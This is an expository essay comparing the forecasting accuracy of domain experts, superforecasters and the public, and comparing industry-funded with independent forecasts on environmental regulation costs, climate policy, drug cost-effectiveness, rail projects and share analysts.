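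The academics' average forecast was close to the results and more accurate than the forecasts of 96% of the individual academics. DellaVigna and Pope found that citations, rank, field and experience with this kind of experiment did not predict an academic's accuracy. As a group, the academics beat the nonexperts at predicting how much work people would do, but not at ranking the schemes from best to worst, which is mostly what an employer choosing between two bonus plans needs.

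The same economists later asked 70 behavioural experts how the results would change with different participants or a different task. The results hardly changed, and the experts had "at best, a mixed" record, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Experts Are Often Bad at Predicting Test Results*.

In two forecasting tournaments, social scientists were on average no more accurate than simple statistical rules, such as assuming that a figure would stay at its historical average, or than the combined forecast of 802 members of the public. Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues (2023) ran the tournaments for *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*. They gave the scientists past data on subjects such as political polarisation, life satisfaction and racial bias, and asked for monthly forecasts for the coming year. They collected 359 forecasts from 86 teams in the first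 tournament and 546 from 120 teams in the second.

However, teams of social scientists were more accurate if they had published on the subject they were forecasting, drew on several disciplines, used simpler models, or worked from past data. Specialist knowledge therefore did help teams outperform other social scientists. The public was also hard to beat, because averaging 802 people's guesses removes most of their individual errors.

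### What COVID-19 experts knew, and what they foresaw

In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public for four predictions about the pandemic (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, 2021). The experts were epidemiologists, statisticians, modellers, clinicians and one virologist. The table gives each group's median answer, with a separate column for the quarter of the public respondents who scored highest on a numeracy test. All the outcomes except deaths are estimates.

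| Prediction for the end of 2020 | Experts | Numerate public | All public | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the UK | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| Infections in the UK | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 | 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 30 | 50 | 4.6 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 30 | 40 | 11.8 |

The experts were closer on every question, but their lead was much larger on some than on others. The share of infected people who die depends mostly on the disease, and scientists had already published early estimates of it. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the experts knew these estimates. The number of deaths by December also depended on what governments and the public would do over the next eight months, and on that question the experts' typical answer was only somewhat closer than the public's. The experts' greater technical knowledge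 helped most with what was already settled.

Recchia and colleagues also asked each person for four ranges, each of which the person was 75% sure contained the right answer, so about three of the four should have contained it. On average, 1.8 of the experts' ranges did, compared with 0.7 for the numerate public and 0.5 for the public as a whole. Most of the experts probably answered without preparation or a model to consult, and journalists get many of their predictions this way.

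In this survey, experts predicted better than laypeople. It did not include practised forecasters, and Recchia and colleagues warn against concluding that untrained experts would beat them too. There is little evidence on that point, and it is mixed. In mid-March 2020, eighteen American specialists in modelling infectious diseases predicted how many US cases officials would have reported by 29 March. Their pooled 80% range was 10,500 to 81,500. The true figure was 139,061, which was higher than fifteen of the eighteen had given as their highest estimate. IFP says that Metaculus users beat a panel of experts at predicting American cases and deaths. In early May, however, the specialists came closer than Metaculus users when predicting American deaths by the end of the year. The specialists' median forecast was 256,000, the Metaculus users' was 197,000, and the final count was 379,705.

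The modellers improved over the course of the surveys. In *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, McAndrew and Reich (2022) compared the modellers' forecasts of new weekly cases with those of an imaginary unskilled forecaster. The median modeller did worse than this baseline in the first five surveys and better in seven of the last eight. Practice may have helped, as it did in the Good Judgment Project. But McAndrew and Reich also changed how they asked the questions, and growth may have become easier to predict after the first explosive weeks.

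*Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* (Munday, Rosello and colleagues, 2025) compared experts' forecasts with those of two mathematical models during an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Fifteen experts took part, eight to ten in a typical month, and many were working in the area or had just left it. They forecast which districts would have new cases, and the models did the same using past cases, each district's population and which districts were near each other. The experts' pooled forecast was about as accurate as the models' forecasts, but the models were usually better at ranking the districts by risk. In December 2019 the experts gave the district of Mandima a 72% chance of at least two cases, and it had none. In January they gave Beni no chance of reaching twenty, and it had 22. The experts knew about the roads and the armed conflict, which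 weren't in the models, but that didn't make their forecasts better overall.

### Experts forecasting progress in their own fields

The largest direct comparison of domain experts with superforecasters is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about threats to humanity such as pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and AI. The organisers rewarded accuracy and explanations that helped others forecast better.

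By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute published the scores that September. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. The gap was about as large as the one between an average participant and one in the bottom 3%.

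Experts and generalists tied overall, but their relative accuracy varied by subject. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, though the experts did so by less. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best AI score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
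| Best AI score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' forecasts about climate technology were further off than the superforecasters'. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times too high and the experts' was 60 times too high.

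The experts may have done better on AI because people who build AI systems have a better sense of where they are heading. Leech and Yagudin had guessed in 2022, with 40% confidence, that machine learning might be technical enough for expertise to help. But the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, and they were more accurate where progress was fast and less accurate where it was slow. Optimism about their own fields would produce both results without any forecasting skill. Six outcomes in two fields are too few to distinguish between these explanations, particularly as the four AI results all reflect the same surge of progress.

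Neither the typical superforecaster nor the typical expert in the 2022 tournament beat two simple rules, that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or figures that change slowly. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual forecast, but still not clearly better than extending the trend.

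### Why people who understand a subject may forecast it badly

Weather forecasters are well calibrated, and Recchia and colleagues attribute differences in calibration between groups of experts partly to feedback. Someone who forecasts the chance of rain every evening finds out the next day whether it rained. A historian of the Middle East may make one public prediction about a war, with no probability attached, and never go back to it. After thirty years of work, the historian may know a great deal about the region but nothing about how often such predictions come true.

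Experts also know many causes of events, and these make convincing stories. A specialist on a country may list a dozen correct reasons to expect a coup and still not know how rarely countries with the same problems have one. Tetlock says that people expect too much change in the short term, and someone who knows more about a country can imagine more ways for it to change.

Experts' incentives matter too. Recchia and colleagues cite a finding by Tetlock that experts who advised governments and spoke to the media more often were also more overconfident. This may be because confidence attracts invitations or because confident people seek them out. IFP adds that experts may hold back their real opinions because of professional obligations or fear for their reputations, as the energy researcher Ajay Gambhir suggested about solar costs. Tournaments reduce this problem by rewarding only accuracy,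 so an expert might say 90% on television and 65% in a tournament while believing the same thing.

Generalists also do well partly because experts share what they know. Skilled forecasters read specialists' papers, use their models and start from their estimates. On most tournament questions, a superforecaster can learn the relevant facts in an afternoon because experts spent years establishing them. A society that dispensed with its experts would therefore lose the forecasts too. Experts also explain causes, which a minister needs to understand to reduce deaths. The British superforecaster Michael Story reports that during the pandemic, a senior government adviser found explanations of how the virus spread more useful than forecasts.

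### What the tournaments leave out

The experts in most of these studies volunteered, so people who dislike giving probabilities and many of the busiest specialists probably did not take part. Recchia and colleagues, who found their experts through social media, point out that scientists on official advisory committees are a different group whose forecasts are harder to study. Committee members might forecast better than the volunteers, since governments select them for their knowledge, or worse, since governments may also prefer people who agree with them.

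Few of the questions are highly technical, because organisers want many people to be able to answer them. Leech and Yagudin accept that generalists would fail in fields such as research mathematics, where they might not understand the question. In 1980, a superforecaster with no training in physics could probably have matched Exxon's economists at forecasting the price of oil, but not its scientists at estimating how much extra heat a doubling of carbon dioxide would trap. But the superforecaster could have looked up the published estimate, which is largely what Exxon's planners did for their 1982 graph.

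Tournament questions also usually run for only weeks or months, and seldom for more than three years. Over such short periods, a forecast of "no change" is hard to beat because most things don't change much. Over forty years, the effects of a steady physical cause accumulate, and Exxon's climate projections easily beat "no change". Tournaments may therefore understate the value of technical knowledge for distant questions that depend on physics. They offer little evidence on whether it helps with distant questions that depend on human decisions. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) acknowledge in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that tournaments are poorly suited to distant questions, because the answers come too slowly for anyone to learn from them.

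So far, short-term accuracy hasn't shown whose long-term views to trust. In the 2022 tournament, people who did well on the 38 questions with known answers were about as worried about threats to humanity by 2100 as people who did badly. More of the questions will have answers in 2030, which should show whether the people who forecast well over three years also do so over eight.

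## Industry-funded and independent forecasts compared

Tournaments reward people only for accuracy, but a drug maker that forecasts the value of its own drug may gain more from a favourable number than from an accurate one. To measure the effect of such a financial interest, researchers compare interested parties' forecasts with independent ones or with what happened. Comparing them only with what happened isn't enough, because if an industry's forecast was too high, independent forecasts may have been too high as well. The financial interest can explain only the difference between the industry's error and the independent forecasters' error.

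### What environmental rules cost

Before a US agency issues a major rule, it estimates what companies will spend to comply, and the companies often publish their own estimates. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) compared regulators' estimates with later costs for 25 rules, most of them from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. They generally called an estimate accurate if the actual figure was within 25% of it.

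| Regulators' estimate of | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Cost per unit of pollution avoided | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Amount of pollution avoided | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

In this sample, agencies overstated total costs six times as often as they understated them, although some critics say that agencies understate the cost of rules they want to issue. (The paper's abstract gives six as the number of total cost estimates that were too low, but six is the count for unit costs.)

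Companies often found cheaper ways to comply than anyone had foreseen. In a case outside the sample, officials setting a limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle expected farmers to have to destroy at least 17,000 animals. Once the limit was official, farmers took precautions and destroyed three. Overestimates were most common under flexible rules. Eight of the 25 rules used tradable permits or charges instead of telling each company what to do, and regulators overestimated the unit costs of seven of them. Among the other 17, they overestimated five, underestimated six and got six about right. According to Farber's *(Mis)Estimating Regulatory Costs*, the EPA's reappraisal of its mercury rule also pointed to the value of letting companies choose how to comply.

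The agencies' estimates are not fully independent of industry. Agencies get much of their data from companies, which usually know more than regulators about their own options, and the EPA's contractors hire industry experts who are often former employees. Overestimates are also more likely to go uncorrected. Companies complain if an estimate is far too low, and the agency corrects it, but nobody has much reason to complain about one that is far too high.

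Harrington and colleagues did not score the industry's forecasts, but they cite a 1980 study by the consulting firm Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett that compared forecasts of spending on pollution equipment with what companies reported spending. The EPA's forecasts ranged from 26% too low to 156% too high, and the industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. The data were crude, but if the result is right, companies' better access to information did not make their public forecasts more accurate than the EPA's.

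The EPA paid for part of the 1999 study, and Richard Morgenstern was on leave from a senior post there. A finding that it overestimates costs helps the EPA, whose opponents accuse it of hiding them. But the study also found that regulators often overestimated how much pollution a rule would prevent, which does not help the agency, and it lists its conclusion for every rule. A 2015 policy brief from Canada's Smart Prosperity Institute makes a much stronger claim, that anticipated costs are usually at least double the actual ones and often ten times as high or more. The brief argues for environmental regulation and illustrates the claim with four case studies, so the 1999 study's milder result, from 25 rules, deserves more weight. Reviewing old estimates can embarrass an agency. Such reviews remain uncommon, although every US administration since Jimmy Carter's has tried to promote them, according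 to Kopits, Fraas and Wolverton.

### The price of a ton of sulphur dioxide

People who argue that industry exaggerates the cost of regulation most often cite the US acid rain programme. Under a 1990 law, power companies needed an allowance for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted, and could buy and sell allowances. The price of an allowance roughly equals the cost of avoiding one more ton, because a company that can avoid a ton for less than the price will do so and sell its spare allowance.

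| | Dollars per ton |
|---|---|
| Highest early industry estimate | 1,500 |
| Government forecasts around 1990 | roughly 500 to 750 |
| Allowance price in 1997 | 75 |
| Allowance price at the start of 1999 | about 150 |

Taking the 1999 price as the outcome:

Industry's error: 1,500 − 150 = 1,350
Government's error: between 500 − 150 = 350 and 750 − 150 = 600
Difference: between 750 and 1,000

The industry's stake could therefore explain at most about three quarters of its error, and perhaps only a little over half. Even these estimates favor the critics' case, because they use $1,500, the top of the industry's range.

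Much of the rest came from developments that surprised everyone. Forecasters had assumed that scrubbers, which remove sulphur from a plant's exhaust, would work about 85% of the time and capture 80 to 85% of the sulphur. In practice both figures were around 95%. If a scrubber removes nothing while it is out of service, that changes the cost per ton as follows:

Expected share of sulphur removed: 0.85 × 0.825 = 70%
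Actual share: 0.95 × 0.95 = 90%
Cost per ton, for a scrubber at the same price: 70 ÷ 90 = 78% of the forecast

Better scrubbers would thus have cut the cost by only about a fifth, and cheap low-sulphur coal probably mattered more. Engineers had expected older boilers to tolerate a mixture with 5% low-sulphur coal, but some could burn one with 40%. Railway deregulation had also made it cheaper to bring that coal east, which would have cut emissions by about two million tons even without the law.

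The comparison of prices is limited because a low price for the last ton doesn't mean the whole programme was cheap. Companies had already spent heavily on scrubbers, so the government's forecast of the total cost of the first phase was about right.

### Economists paid to forecast the cost of climate policy

Mobil's advertisements against the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty to limit rich countries' emissions, cited forecasts of economic harm as well as doubts about the science. The API, the oil industry's trade association, had paid a consulting firm, Charles River Associates, for the forecasts. *Weaponizing economics* (Franta, 2021) follows the firm's work for the industry from 1991 to the 2010s.

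In 1991 the economist David Montgomery calculated for the API that cutting US emissions by 20% would require a carbon tax of $200 a ton and reduce national income by 1.7% by 2020. A Department of Energy report that year put the necessary tax higher, at $500, but the department served under President George H. W. Bush, whose administration opposed such cuts. In 1998, under President Clinton, who supported the Kyoto treaty, the oil-funded consultants put the treaty's cost to the United States at $100 billion a year, ten times the government's figure. Both administrations had a political interest in the estimates.

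The consultants' assumptions were enough to produce high cost estimates, even without false data. They assumed that the economy was already working as well as it could, so any limit on emissions had to do some harm. They also assumed that people would cut emissions mainly by using less energy, since clean energy would always cost six times as much as fossil fuel, or four times in the optimistic case. They put no value on avoiding climate change. Under these assumptions, the model could only estimate the size of the loss.

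The consultants' 1997 study also assumed that without a treaty, emissions in rich countries would grow by about 60% by 2030. To see why this matters, suppose that emissions start at 100, that the treaty holds them there, and that each further cut is harder than the last, so that the total cost grows with the square of the cut:

Growth of 60% without the treaty: a cut of 60, and 60² = 3,600
Growth of 20% without the treaty: a cut of 20, and 20² = 400

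An economist who expects three times as much growth as another will forecast nine times the cost, even if they agree about everything else. Rich countries' emissions are lower now than in 1997, though partly because of climate policies.

The forecast can't be tested because the United States never ratified the treaty, but its assumption about clean energy can be checked, and it was badly wrong. Solar power was the largest source of growth in the world's energy supply in 2025, which would be very unlikely if it cost six times as much as fossil fuel. Yet Montgomery told Congress in 1997 that the uncertainties about cost were "all on the upside".

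Economic theory sometimes predicts that companies will understate their costs. Harrington and colleagues describe a 1977 model by the economist Evan Kwerel in which a company facing a pollution tax gains by doing so, because a regulator who thinks cuts are cheap will expect a low tax to be enough. With tradable permits, the company gains by exaggerating its costs, because a regulator who thinks cuts are expensive will issue more permits. The oil industry instead exaggerated the cost of a tax, presumably because it hoped to have no tax at all.

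Paul Bernstein, one of the consultants, told Franta that he still considered the analyses sound, but regretted that he had not been able to "tell what I feel is the whole story". He thought the API had known in advance that the model would show a cost. He also said that a modelling group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which also had oil company funding, did similar work. The money may have influenced both groups, or their assumptions may have been common among economists at the time, so that the API had only to hire people who already made them. A company that hires this way gets a favourable forecast from sincere people. A 1978 handbook for regulated industries, which Franta quotes, recommended hiring leading experts and added that they "must not recognize that they have lost their objectivity".

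People who heard the firm's results often could not take the API's interest into account. In a 1992 letter to The New York Times, an API executive cited the results without mentioning who had paid for them, and a member of Congress later called the firm "independent". Benjamin Franta also has an interest, since he has been a consulting expert in climate litigation. The assumptions he describes come from published reports that anyone can read, but the details of the models remain secret.

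### Whether a drug is worth its price

Health services and insurers often decide whether to pay for a drug by its cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY). A year in full health counts as one QALY and a year in poor health as a fraction of one. If a new drug costs $20,000 more than the old one and gives patients half a QALY more, it costs $40,000 per QALY gained. Analysts usually project the benefits far beyond the clinical trials, so the result is partly a forecast.

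In *Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis* (2022), Xie and Zhou, who had no outside funding, examined 8,192 published analyses. Drug, device and biotechnology companies had funded 2,437 of them. Among treatments that were both better and more expensive than the alternative, the cost per quality-adjusted life year was 33% lower in the company-funded analyses than in the others, after adjustment for disease and study design.

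| Result of the analysis | Company-funded | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 per QALY | 78% | 65% |
| Over $150,000 per QALY, or worse and more expensive | 7% | 19% |

Companies may pay mainly for studies of products that really are good value, which could explain this gap without bias. Two further results make that explanation less likely. First, the gap was significant in analyses that relied on a model, but not in those that used patient data from a trial, where analysts have fewer assumptions to choose. However, only about a tenth of the analyses were trial-based, so a gap among them would have been harder to detect. Second, company-funded analyses were more likely to get high marks for quality, and the gap persisted among well-rated studies. An insurer that checked only whether a study followed good practice would therefore still have received more favorable results from company-funded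 studies.

Studies by rival companies are better evidence of funding bias, because the rivals can't both have the better product. *Appropriateness of strategy comparisons in cost-effectiveness analyses of infant pneumococcal vaccination* (Scheffer, Coffeng and O'Mahony, 2023) reviewed 29 analyses of vaccines for infants in rich countries. Pfizer makes one of the two leading vaccines and GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) the other. All eleven Pfizer-funded studies favoured Pfizer's vaccine. Of the ten GSK-funded studies that compared the two, nine favoured GSK's. The better vaccine may vary by country, since prices and diseases do, but it is very unlikely that each company happened to study the countries where its own was better.

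*When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention*, a review of cholesterol drugs, also found that every company-funded study concluded the sponsor's drug was good value, even compared with competing drugs of the same type.

### Bias without false data

In the vaccine studies, analysts could change the answer by leaving out an alternative. Suppose an old vaccine costs a country $1 million and gives its children 100 extra QALYs, while a new one costs $2 million and gives them 110:

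New vaccine against no vaccine: $2,000,000 ÷ 110 = about $18,000 per QALY
New vaccine against the old one: $1,000,000 ÷ 10 = $100,000 per QALY

Both sums are correct, but a country already using the older vaccine needs the second. Of the 22 company-funded studies, 16 left out the older vaccine, compared with two of the seven others. The difference was of borderline statistical significance. Scheffer and colleagues judged the comparisons fully sound in only four of the 29 studies, and found no clear link between funding and soundness in this small sample.

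A sponsor can also choose a question that suits its product. *Industry-sponsored economic studies in oncology vs studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations* examined 150 studies of cancer care. Industry-funded studies were about two and a half times as likely as nonprofit-funded ones to be cost-minimisation analyses, which assume that two treatments work equally well and compare only their costs. Such an analysis would suit a company whose drug is cheaper but no better. The API's consultants similarly considered only costs.

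Sponsors can also skew the published evidence by choosing which results to publish. Five honest teams might estimate the cost of the same treatment at $30,000, $45,000, $60,000, $75,000 and $90,000 per QALY, an average of $60,000. If the sponsor publishes only the results below $50,000, readers will see an average of $37,500, although nobody has altered a number. Xie and Zhou suspect similar selection in their own data, where about 70% of published results were under $50,000 and only about 20% were over $100,000. If companies withheld unfavorable results more often than others did, that would account for part of the 33% gap.

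### Railways that cost more and carry fewer people

People who want to build a railway have reason to forecast a low cost and many passengers. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the budget at the time of the decision to build with the final cost, adjusted for inflation, for 258 transport projects in 20 countries. The final cost was higher than the budget in 86% of cases, and 28% higher on average across all projects. The average overrun was 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

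Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2005), in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects*, compared traffic forecasts with actual traffic. For 25 rail projects, passenger forecasts were 106% too high on average, so trains carried about half the expected number. (Including two unusual German projects reduces the average to 65%.) The forecast for Bangkok's Skytrain was two and a half times too high, leaving its owners with idle carriages and platforms longer than the trains. Forecasts for 183 road projects were often very inaccurate as well, but about as many were too low as too high, and actual traffic was 9.5% above forecast on average.

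Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that the best explanation for the cost overruns was lying. They argued that honest mistakes should make some forecasts too high and others too low, and should shrink as forecasters learn, but overruns had not shrunk in seventy years. Their evidence included Martin Wachs's interviews with American transit planners, many of whom said they had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. They admitted that they hadn't conclusively proved their case, which would require asking many more forecasters about their intentions.

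The conclusion provoked an unusually bitter dispute. TransportXtra's *Academics clash over causes of transport project cost rises* quotes the critics Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui as saying that "no evidence at all" supports delusion or deception as the main cause. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, also reject the more charitable explanation that planners are sincerely overoptimistic, arguing that the data and methods behind it are flawed.

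Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) raise a more useful objection in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, showing that overruns can arise even when forecasts are unbiased. Suppose every proposed railway would really cost $100 million, and honest forecasters put half of them at $80 million and half at $120 million. Their forecasts are right on average. But if the government builds only the railways forecast to cost under $100 million, each one will cost 25% more than forecast. This would also explain why forecasters never learn, since there is nothing wrong with their methods. An earlier version of the paper, *Optimism bias in project appraisal* (2013), adds that forecasts can remain useful for choosing projects even when they are very uncertain.

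Either deception or selection among honest forecasts could explain the difference between rail and road. Governments often fund roads by formula, so a highway department with a fixed budget wants accurate costs and has little reason to lie. But a formula also leaves less room for choosing projects because their forecasts look good, so selecting among honest forecasts would produce the same pattern. Wachs's interviews are therefore the strongest evidence of deception, but they covered only a few American transit projects. Neither of the two large studies had independent forecasts for the same projects, which would have helped show how much of the error came from the promoters' stake.

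### Share analysts with a conflict of interest

Share analysts allow a cleaner comparison, because analysts with and without a conflict of interest forecast the same companies' profits at the same time, and the results are known within months. Investment banks earn fees by helping companies sell shares, so their analysts have a reason to please those companies. Lin and McNichols (1998) found that analysts whose banks had managed a company's share sale made more favourable recommendations and forecast faster long-term growth than analysts at other banks, but their earnings forecasts were generally no higher. Jacob, Rock and Weber (2008) found that analysts at investment banks forecast short-term earnings more accurately and less optimistically than analysts at independent research firms.

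For stock recommendations, though, Barber, Lehavy and Trueman (2007) found that shares the independent firms recommended buying outperformed those the banks recommended buying by about eight percentage points a year. But the banks' advice to hold or sell did better than the independents'. An investor could reasonably have relied on a bank's forecast of next year's profits while ignoring its advice to buy.

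One plausible reason is that the banks could afford better analysts. Another is that a poor earnings forecast embarrasses an analyst within the year, whereas insincere advice to buy a share is hard to prove, because shares fall for many reasons. In 2002, however, New York's attorney general published emails in which Merrill Lynch analysts privately disparaged shares that the bank was publicly recommending. These analysts evidently had the skill to see the companies' problems but were not candid about them.

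Medical research offers a rough parallel. A network meta-analysis combines many trials to compare treatments that no single trial has compared. *Does type of funding affect reporting in network meta-analysis* matched 25 industry-funded datasets with 25 others. All the industry-funded analyses had favourable overall conclusions, compared with 80% of the others. Where the estimated treatment effects could be compared, they did not differ importantly, but with so few pairs the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

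### Objections to the comparisons

Independent forecasters have funders and leanings too. In a comment on the drug study, *Facilitating bias in cost-effectiveness analysis* points out that a lack of industry money does not make a model neutral. An academic may have built a career on one approach, and a health service gains if a drug looks poor value and its price comes down. This is a good reason not to treat the independent figure as the truth, but a weaker reason to ignore the gap, because independent forecasters' leanings vary and partly cancel out, whereas everyone who works for a sponsor faces the same pressure. Xie and Zhou also classed studies as independent if they named no sponsor. If companies had secretly paid for some of those, the real gap would be larger.

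Another objection is that an industry may forecast the cost of one rule and then face an easier one. A 1997 study of twelve American rules found that officials had made cost-saving changes to all of them during drafting. The EPA predicted that a ban on the weedkiller dinoseb would cost peanut farmers about $70 million in the first year, but it then let them use another chemical, and they saved about $400,000 a year. The forecast may have been fair for the original ban. Comparing the cost per unit of pollution removed reduces this problem, because that cost depends less on how much of the rule survives. By this measure, Harrington and colleagues found that regulators overestimated the cost of inflexible rules no more often than they underestimated it, so much of their apparent bias disappears. Industry forecasts might also look better by this measure, but the study did not test them.

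Delay can also make an industry forecast look like scaremongering. Companies protest that a rule would bankrupt them, the government postpones it, and engineers use the time to find a cheaper method. The original forecast may still have been accurate for a rule that took effect at once. Delay can't be the full explanation, though, since American vehicle inspections came years late and still cost more per unit of pollution removed than the EPA had forecast.

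### Research for use and research for persuasion

Most of these forecasts were meant to persuade someone, such as a legislature, an insurer or an investor, so they are poor evidence about the forecasts companies make for their own decisions. A power company that exaggerates the price of a scrubber to Congress still needs the real price when it decides whether to buy one. The oil industry paid for both Exxon's 1982 climate briefing, which was meant for the company's own use, and the API's economic studies, which were meant to persuade. A forecast's funder is therefore less informative than its intended readers and what they were going to do with it.

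Research that a company uses to make its own decisions can still be wrong, as Exxon's shale forecasts were, but managers who rely on it have no reason to want it wrong in a particular direction. But managers also have superiors to impress, which can bias forecasts. The planners Wachs interviewed, for example, were writing for officials who wanted their projects approved. Outsiders seldom see internal research unless the company releases it, and the company can choose to release only the parts that help it.

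A forecast that begins as an honest mistake can become a deliberate deception. In the 1880s, French engineers, misled by their success at Suez, underestimated the cost of a canal through Panama. According to Harrington and colleagues, when the company's leaders learned how hard the work was, they refused to revise the figure because they feared the share price would collapse.
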